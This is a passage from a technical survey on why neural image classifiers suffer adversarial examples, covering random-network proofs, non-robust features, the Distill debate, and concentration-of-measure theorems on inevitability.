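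*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proved the result for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, if each layer is narrower than the last. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one gradient step is enough in two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any fixed number of layers and most widths. Their proof shows that these networks compute functions very close to linear ones. They also found that a random network's output can be nearly constant if the number of layers grows quickly enough with the size of the input. A nearly constant output rules out adversarial examples, an exception that fits the linear explanation.

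Image classifiers are often convolutional, and their shared weights make the proofs harder. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional networks with ReLU units and any fixed number of layers. The proof relies on high-dimensional geometry instead of near-linearity, and it gives no method for finding the examples. Its distance bound is ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of values at each position in the input. A colour photograph has only three values per position, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

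Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained the shorter distance, in which d counts all the values in the input. They proved that a single gradient step of about this length reverses the output with a probability of at least 95%. The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output is no larger than some constant a.
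2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Moving against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output at a rate of at least 2C/3. Over a distance of 2a/C, the output falls by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so it becomes negative. The third fact is the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed.

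The theorem requires a fixed number of layers and smooth units, so it excludes ReLU but covers smoothed versions of it. Every layer, including the input, must have enough channels (values per position), and the number of channels must not grow much from one layer to the next. A typical image classifier breaks these last two conditions because its first layer turns three colour values into about 64 channels. The theorem therefore makes early vulnerability in such classifiers likely but does not prove it.

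### What training changes

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, answered this for two-layer ReLU networks in the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the weights. Theorists often study this regime because they can prove that such networks learn and generalise well. With high probability over the starting weights, every network whose weights stay close enough to these has a robust error of at least 90%, at a budget of roughly 1/√d for inputs of length 1. This holds for any data and any training method that keeps the weights that close, including adversarial training.

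The theorem applies only to extremely wide networks, with at least about 9 million hidden units for images the size of MNIST digits. In experiments, though, Wang and colleagues saw robust accuracy drop sharply near the predicted budget, and rise when they let the weights move further from their initial values. Robust training may therefore have to undo much of the random initialization.

In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) separated vulnerability caused by random starting weights from vulnerability caused by the learning task. They analysed networks learning a quadratic rule from unlimited data, so the networks could not fit chance patterns in a sample. A badly scaled random start made lazily trained networks less robust. In some settings, robustness could only get worse as test error fell.

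In practice, convolutional networks move much further from their starting weights, but they may keep some of their initial sensitivity. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training the slopes of the loss shrank on training images and grew on test images, and that the gap widened with √n. They suggested that networks tend to return to their initial slopes away from the training images. If so, overfitting plays a limited part in the linear explanation, because training makes the network less sensitive only near the training images.

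If a network can be vulnerable before it sees any data, then memorised noise and wrong labels are not necessary causes of the vulnerability. Better data will not remove it unless training also removes the network's initial sensitivity.

But random weights cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation built for one acts on the other like random noise. In the ImageNet example, it would shift the second network's score by about 0.015 instead of 5.9. Yet an attack on one of Goodfellow's twelve maxout networks, which all started from different random weights, fooled the average of all twelve on most digits. Training must have given those networks similar sensitivities, most likely because they all learnt from the same digits.

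## Non-robust features: predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that separately trained networks may share weaknesses because they learn the same real patterns. Photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class in both training images and new ones. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a very small change to the image.

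### Useful and robustly useful features

Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, and scale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change δ to each image:

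E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell cats from dogs, one of outline and one of texture, and an attacker can shift either by 0.1. Scaling the texture measurement to a variance of 1 multiplies it by 20, so the attacker's shift grows from 0.1 to 2.

| | Outline | Texture |
|---|---|---|
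| Values in ordinary pictures | +1 or −1 | +0.05 or −0.05 |
| Pictures in which the sign matches the label | 90% | 99% |
| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Attacker's shift after scaling | 0.1 | 2 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.70 | −1.02 |

Ordinary training favours texture because texture predicts the label better than outline does. Under attack, a classifier that relies on texture gets every picture wrong, while one that relies on outline still gets 90% right.

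Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a general formula for features that are weighted sums of pixels. For an L-infinity budget ε it is

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × (sum of absolute weights) / (standard deviation of the feature before scaling).

The product of ε and the absolute weights is the shift described in the linear explanation. Dividing it by the feature's standard deviation compares the shift with the feature's normal variation, so a feature is fragile if an attacker can move it much further than it usually varies across ordinary images. Goh looked for such features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Individually, fine-grained patterns were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones. Adding many of the fine-grained patterns together produced a feature that was useful but not robust.

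### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

If non-robust features make classifiers vulnerable, ordinary training on images without them should produce a more robust network. Nobody can delete such features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Show it a training image and record the activity in its last hidden layer, from which it computes the class scores.
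3. Take another training image at random and adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same activity.
4. Give the adjusted image the first image's label, and repeat this for the whole training set.
5. Train a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so anything the robust network ignores should carry no information about the class. A control version of the rebuilt training set used an ordinary network as the filter.

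| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The results were the same when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the rebuilt images do not simply encode the filter's weights.

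The gain is much smaller under L-infinity attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured only 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the rebuilding and got 42.2% at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network got 83.2% and 61.6%.

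Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on rebuilt images as a filter to rebuild the images again. The new images looked like those from an ordinary network, which suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. They argue that this happened because robust features can themselves consist of many non-robust ones, so a training set cannot force a network to use only the robust combination. The experiment shows that the choice of training images affects robustness, but not that the two kinds of feature can be cleanly separated.

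### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog.
3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify it as the target.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
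5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version, the targets are random, so what people see in a picture barely helps to predict its label. In the other, each picture gets the label of the next class on the list, so every dog is labelled "frog". A network that learnt the visible shapes in that version would label dogs in the test set as frogs and get almost everything wrong.

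| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of animals from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues got similar results there, with 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for shifted classes.

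Several controls support the result. When Ilyas and colleagues also shifted the test labels by one class, the network trained on shifted classes got only 16.2% of them right, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible shapes. Perturbations built with an adversarially trained network had the opposite effect. A new network trained on images with these perturbations got 5.8% of the true labels right and 65.5% of the shifted ones. The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected separately by other researchers, with accuracies of 55% for random targets and 44% for shifted classes. Repeated use of the same test images therefore cannot explain it.

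### From the relabelled images to real patterns

The argument against overfitting runs as follows:

1. In the set with shifted classes, the visible content points to the wrong class, so only the perturbations can teach a network to classify ordinary images correctly.
2. A network trained on that set classifies new, unaltered images far better than chance.
3. The perturbations therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class.
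4. An attack on an ordinary network produced these perturbations, so some of the patterns that make that network vulnerable also predict the class of new images.
5. Chance patterns in the training sample would not do this, so the vulnerability is not only an accident of the sample.

If this is right, collecting more images of the same kind would not remove the weakness, because the patterns would also predict the labels of the new images, and training on them would reinforce the network's use of those patterns. The philosophical essay *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) draws the same conclusion, and suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or they cannot take in details spread across a whole image.

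The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a different kind of experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers kept only the parts of each test image that lay along the main directions of a collection of adversarial perturbations. The network's accuracy barely changed, so it classified images using much the same directions that an attacker would use against it.

Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses the patterns for one also reverses them for the other. This can happen even if the networks had no training images in common, as when each was trained on a different half of MNIST.

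Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the images with shifted classes, which they had perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. When trained normally instead, the designs that learnt more from these images were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Five designs are a small sample, but the results could have contradicted the explanation.

The theory also fits the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require more data. A robust classifier has to ignore some of the information in each image, so it may need more images to learn the same task.

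### Why training gives faint patterns large weights

Ilyas and colleagues also mathematically solved a case with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves. For example, one measurement might average +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 250. The second measurement gets more weight because it varies so little.

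A typical picture of the positive class scores 4 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 29. A change with an L2 norm of 0.2 can lower this score by 50, to −21. That change is small by the attacker's measure, but it is ten standard deviations of the faint measurement. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this mismatch between how the attacker measures change and how the data naturally vary.

For small budgets, and with a slight simplification, they proved that adversarial training leaves the averages alone but treats each variance v as if it were

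v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ shrinks as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the weights become about 2.3 and 0.9. The typical score is then 2.4, and the same change lowers it by only 0.5. The classifier is right on about 98% of ordinary pictures, whereas the original classifier was right on practically all of them.

In Tanay and Griffin's account of the tilted boundary, the directions in which images hardly vary carry little information about the class, but here the faint measurement predicts the class better.

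*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies a similar contrast in images made of patches. Robust features, such as a cat's ears, are strong but appear in only a few patches, while most other patches contain faint texture that looks like noise to people. A network that relies on this texture classifies ordinary images well but fails on perturbed ones.

### Whether the labels leaked something else

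In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on Ilyas and colleagues' paper, with their replies. Some commenters offered other explanations for what the new network had learnt from the relabelled images.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the labels, but perturbing each image to move the feature by 0.1 towards the new label's value restores a weak correlation, which a network could learn to amplify.

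Goh measured this by training a linear model on only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. With random targets, the model classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so leaked robust features could account for part of the 63.3%, and more complex robust features might account for more. With shifted classes, the model scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so Goh found no sign of leakage. The 43.7% result therefore supports the argument better, even though the accuracy is lower.

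Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly on CIFAR-10, had it label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on those images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of test images correctly. In another experiment, a digit classifier assigned digits to pictures of clothing, and a network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. In Wallace's view, the labels pass on information about the network that produced them, and the relabelling experiment is one case of this.

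Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this supports their view. They argued that if the new network had copied chance patterns from the old one, it would have failed on new images, so its success means that the copied patterns generalise. The reply is convincing for the tests on new photographs. It does not apply to another of Wallace's examples, in which a small network memorised random labels for 32 points. A second network, trained on adversarial versions of those points, recovered 23 of the 32 labels although there was no real pattern to learn. But it was tested on the memorised points, not on new ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on overlap between the features inside a network.

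Goh and Nakkiran also criticised the definition of a non-robust feature as too broad. In the earlier example, a feature could be the sum of the outline and an equally variable but useless measurement that an attacker can shift by 2. After rescaling, this sum has a usefulness of 0.57 without an attack and −0.92 under attack, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its information comes from the robust outline. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but said such mixtures could not explain the result with shifted classes, because the attack would reverse only the useless part. A new network would then link the outline to the wrong class and fail on ordinary images.

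### Adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran showed that an attack can also succeed without using patterns that generalise. The method attacks one ResNet-18 while keeping ten others, trained from different random weights, on the correct answer. At each step it lowers the sum

loss of the attacked network for the wrong class + average loss of the other ten for the right class.

Nakkiran compared the results with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, then repeated the experiment with shifted classes on both kinds of perturbed image.

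| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the chosen wrong answer | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained network gives the same wrong answer | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images: accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer, and a network trained on them learnt only the visible shapes. Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist near the same images. In the PGD results, unlike those of Ilyas and colleagues, the visible shapes had more influence than the perturbations. With an L2 budget of 2.5, however, the perturbations had slightly more influence, at 33.2% against 27.3%. The way the attacker builds the perturbations evidently affects which patterns a new network relies on more.

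Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing accidental faults in classifiers would not be enough, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the dataset alone is responsible. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network could not learn from them, as expected if transfer depends on shared features.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is in ordinary attacks. They trained four more networks of the same design as the attacked one and measured how far a perturbation moved the four networks' average output. They divided this by the usual difference in that output between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the perturbation shifts the other networks' output about as much as a change of class does. If the value is near 0, the perturbation exploits a fault specific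 to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful perturbations at a budget of 1/255 had values below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 36.6%. So very small attacks on ordinary networks depend mostly on faults of individual networks, while larger ones use patterns that the networks share. But these shared patterns could be accidents of a shared training set, as could those in Goodfellow's twelve networks.

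The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 of the pixel range, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Reducing the faults specific to one network therefore left the shared weakness in place, as Engstrom and colleagues had argued.

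### Whether these features help in other tasks

Li and colleagues questioned whether a pattern that is useful only for predicting labels should count as a real feature. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 once from robust features and once from non-robust features. They trained networks on each version using ordinary training on labels and three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images.

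In the worst of the four cases, robust features gave 79% of the original accuracy and non-robust features gave 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This limits the explanation of transfer, since two networks trained on images from the same source share a weakness only if their training tasks are also similar. But the result does not support the overfitting argument, because a pattern can reliably predict the labels of new photographs and still be of little use to a network that has to fill in missing parts of an image.

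Non-robust features are also useful for classifying medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images beat chance on all five. On tissue samples, accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.2%, against 11% for guessing. Part of this accuracy may come from robust features, which can leak in when the targets are random.

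Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, on ordinary test images and on images with corruptions such as blur and noise:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue samples, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

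Non-robust features seem to help accuracy when new images resemble the training images, and to hurt it when image quality changes. If so, patterns that generalise well in the narrow sense would be causing poor generalisation in the wide sense. Chest X-rays for pneumonia were an exception, where adversarial training did not give the best accuracy on corrupted images.

These features may even cause errors on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. Removing fine detail from the photographs in that 4.3% corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of them, so fine detail had probably misled it there. The 4.3% figure itself is weaker evidence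 that these features cause errors, because any two classifiers will disagree on some images.

The misleading detail worked only in its original picture. When Zhang and colleagues copied it onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network repeated the original wrong answer 0.17% of the time. Trimming 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the images from the group that only the robust network got right, but about as many others joined it.

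## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

The explanations so far trace adversarial examples to particular networks, training methods or datasets. In 2018 several research groups argued instead that when inputs have many dimensions, any classifier that makes even a few mistakes must misclassify some point close to almost every input. If this is true of photographs, better training can remove adversarial examples only by making ordinary errors extremely rare.

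### Concentration of measure

If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the number of heads will nearly always be within 100 or so of 5,000. About half of all possible sequences have at least 5,000 heads, and about 98% either have that many or would if at most 100 tosses, 1% of the total, came out differently. The same holds for any other set containing half the sequences. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set containing half of the points has almost every point in it or close to it.

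A small set of errors can also be close to most points. Suppose each value in an image is drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier is wrong only when the first value is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Half of all images have a first value above 0, so they are within 2.33 units of an error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, shows that no other set of errors with the same probability has fewer images within a given distance of it. Any classifier that is wrong 1% of the time therefore has an error within 2.33 units of at least half of all images, and within 4.65 units of at least 99% of them.

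The distance of 2.33 is the same in any number of dimensions. But the length of a typical image grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so a change of that size becomes smaller relative to the image.

| Values per image | Typical length | 2.33 as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 165% |
| 784 (as in MNIST) | 28 | 8.3% |
| 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10) | 55 | 4.2% |
| 150,528 (as in ImageNet) | 388 | 0.6% |

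Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the distance only from 2.33 to 4.75.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on a task with a known solution. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on. A rule that checks whether the point is more or less than 1.15 from the centre is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point.

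They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, yet PGD could still find errors. After each step, the attack moved the point back onto its own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

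They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

z(μ) / √n,

where z(μ) is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in 10 million. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever errors were common enough to count, the measured distance was close to the limit. The networks' errors were about as far from other points as geometry allows, so only a lower error rate could have made the networks much more robust.

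The errors themselves were avoidable, because a simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learnt a perfect solution from 50 million points. When it was trained on only a million points, more than 300 of the ellipsoid's 500 coefficients were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy. The network's estimated error rate was still below one in 10 billion, because the effects of the wrong coefficients largely cancelled out on typical points.

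*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that local overfitting causes such errors. This explanation fits the ellipsoid network, whose errors disappeared with more training data, better than the ReLU network, which was never trained on the same point twice and had a loss below one billionth on new points. The training objective also contributed to the errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from a perfect solution, further training lowered its average loss but introduced errors within 1,000 steps.

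Some standard methods fail on the spheres for a different reason. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to build a robust classifier for this task, but notes that labelling each point by its nearest neighbour does not work. A point on the outer sphere is closer to a random point on the inner sphere (about 1.64 away) than to a random point on its own sphere (about 1.84 away).

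### Theorems that cover any classifier

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space in which measure concentrates. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and that all but fewer than 1% of inputs lie within a distance b of any set containing half of them. The proof has three steps:

1. Assume that at least half of the inputs are further than b from every error.
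2. By concentration, more than 99% of all inputs are within b of that half. The errors make up 1%, so at least one error must be among them, which contradicts the assumption.
3. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error. Applying concentration again to this majority shows that a somewhat larger distance reaches nearly all inputs.

For example, if all 150,528 values of a picture were independent of each other, an attacker could make this classifier fail on at least half of all pictures by changing about 900 (0.6%) of the values in each. Finding the right values might be impractical, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that, for some spaces of this kind, an attacker can find such errors in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the input's size.

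A perfect classifier escapes this theorem because it has no errors to move towards. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. Pixel values between 0 and 1 place every image inside a cube with n dimensions. They assumed that the probability density of a class is never more than U times that of an even spread over the cube, and that the classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

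1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the exponent of the published theorem. If a class fills half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and a distance of 1 is enough for at least 98.6% of its images. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, a distance of 1 changes each value by less than one brightness step.

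Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable depends heavily on the norm. Suppose an image belongs to class A if its top-left pixel's red value is above 0.5, and to class B otherwise. An L2 change of 1 can always cross that boundary, but an L-infinity change of 8/255, the usual limit, can do so for only 6.3% of images. Without further assumptions, therefore, no theorem about the cube of possible images can guarantee adversarial examples for more than 6.3% of images at that limit.

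The example also shows that a change to an image can count as adversarial in this theorem even when the classifier's new answer is correct. An image that crosses the boundary changes class, so a perfect classifier changes its answer too. Mahloujifar and colleagues count only changes that lead to a wrong answer for the altered image. The two definitions usually agree for photographs, because a tiny change rarely alters what a picture shows, but they can disagree for almost every image in a cube filled evenly by its classes.

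Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided assumptions about pixels. They supposed that a generator turns d random numbers, each from a standard bell curve, into an image, as some image generators do. The generator has to be smooth, so that changing the numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t. If no class covers more than half of the images, the share that a change of size η can move to another class is at least

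1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

With η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof applies the Gaussian result to the random numbers and uses smoothness to limit the resulting change in the image. Whether the change is small relative to the image depends on d. If the images are about as long as the lists of random numbers and L is 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's length for d = 100, but 2% for d = 10,000.

Their theorem could also explain transfer without shared non-robust features. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images, then for at least 81% of images there is a change of size 2L that alters both answers. However, the theorem only shows that such a change exists, not that an attack on one classifier would find it.

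All these results need assumptions about how images are distributed. Daniely's proof for convolutional networks with random weights needs no such assumption because it applies a similar inequality to rotations of a single input.

### Errors under random noise

Gaussian noise satisfies the assumptions exactly, since anyone can add it to a photograph. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to connect adversarial examples with ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures. For a flat decision boundary, the distance from a picture to the nearest error is

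σ · z(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

Deep networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each picture, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. On this evidence, adversarial examples are about as close as they would be if the boundary were nearly flat, which supports the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues.

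The formula's prediction can be far off for a single picture. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image with a different wrong label, "indri", at 0.024.

The Gaussian inequality gives a guarantee about the noisy copies that holds for every classifier. If a classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the copies are within 0.23 of an error. The guarantee does not extend to the original photograph.

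If adversarial errors and errors under noise are related, reducing one should reduce the other. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on noisy pictures each reduced both, while defences that had only blocked attackers' gradients did not reduce errors under noise. One exception was the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resisted small perturbations but did no better under noise. Errors under noise are also hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures, so it overfitted in the ordinary sense.

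### Whether photographs are spread out enough

Real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others, so a classifier's errors can lie far from most pictures. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on MNIST by marking off a region along one of the directions in which the digits vary most. The region contained 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the region was 6.59. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. Unlike the networks trained on spheres, this one was far from the geometric limit, so it could have become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

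Fawzi and colleagues found an even larger gap on CIFAR-10. Their theorem implies that a change of at most 10% of a picture's L2 norm can fool any classifier on at least a quarter of pictures. Changes of only about 0.02% fooled two ordinary networks on the same fraction of pictures, and changes of 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. Geometry might limit robustness, but it does not explain why these networks were so far below that limit. A 10% change may also be visible. For a CIFAR-10 picture with typical pixel values of 0.5, it is an L2 distance of about 2.8, more than five times the usual perturbation budget.

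The assumption of Shafahi and colleagues is also much stronger than it looks. One version of their theorem guarantees that a class has at least one adversarial example within an L2 distance of 10 if the class occupies more than about 10^−137 of the cube's volume. In 150,528 dimensions, a box whose sides are 99.8% as long as the cube's has about this volume. A class would therefore be too small for the guarantee if each value in its pictures stayed within 99% of the possible range.

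In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, according to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. A class is localised if nearly all of its images lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real classes are localised by fitting a box around the pictures of each class, aligned with the directions in which the pictures varied most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average side of the box was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96, so the share of the space that the classes filled shrank rapidly as resolution increased. Photographs of food and AI-generated pictures gave similar results. With boxes this small, the inevitability theorem guarantees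 adversarial examples only if an attacker can change values by around half of the full brightness range or more.

The volumes are estimates. The method needs at least 30,000 pictures per class, and the researchers produced most of them by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a much smaller number of originals, so real classes may be more varied than the boxes suggest. The researchers also did not show that the classes are far enough apart, which they consider intractable to test for real photographs. Their measurements undermine the proof that adversarial examples are inevitable without showing that a robust classifier exists.

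Resolution alone does not make the problem harder. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if every MNIST digit is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, the best possible classifier for the enlarged digits can resist the same change per pixel as the best one for the originals. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks roughly matched this result, while ordinary ones became easier to fool as the digits grew. CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although each image has about 3,100 values in both cases. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, how large a change the attacker may make and the norm used to measure it.

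### What human vision implies

People are classifiers too, so a theorem about any classifier applies to them. The theorems might describe photographs even if small changes cannot fool people, because people may make very few errors.

That reply is weak if photographs behave like the Gaussian example. With 150,528 values per picture, keeping most pictures at least 10% of their typical length away from any error would require an error rate of about 10^−329. Nobody could confirm such a rate, and nothing suggests that people achieve it. The theorems of Fawzi and of Shafahi apply even to perfect classifiers, so a low error rate does not exempt a classifier from them. If people resist changes of this size, photographs must be distributed differently from what the theorems assume.

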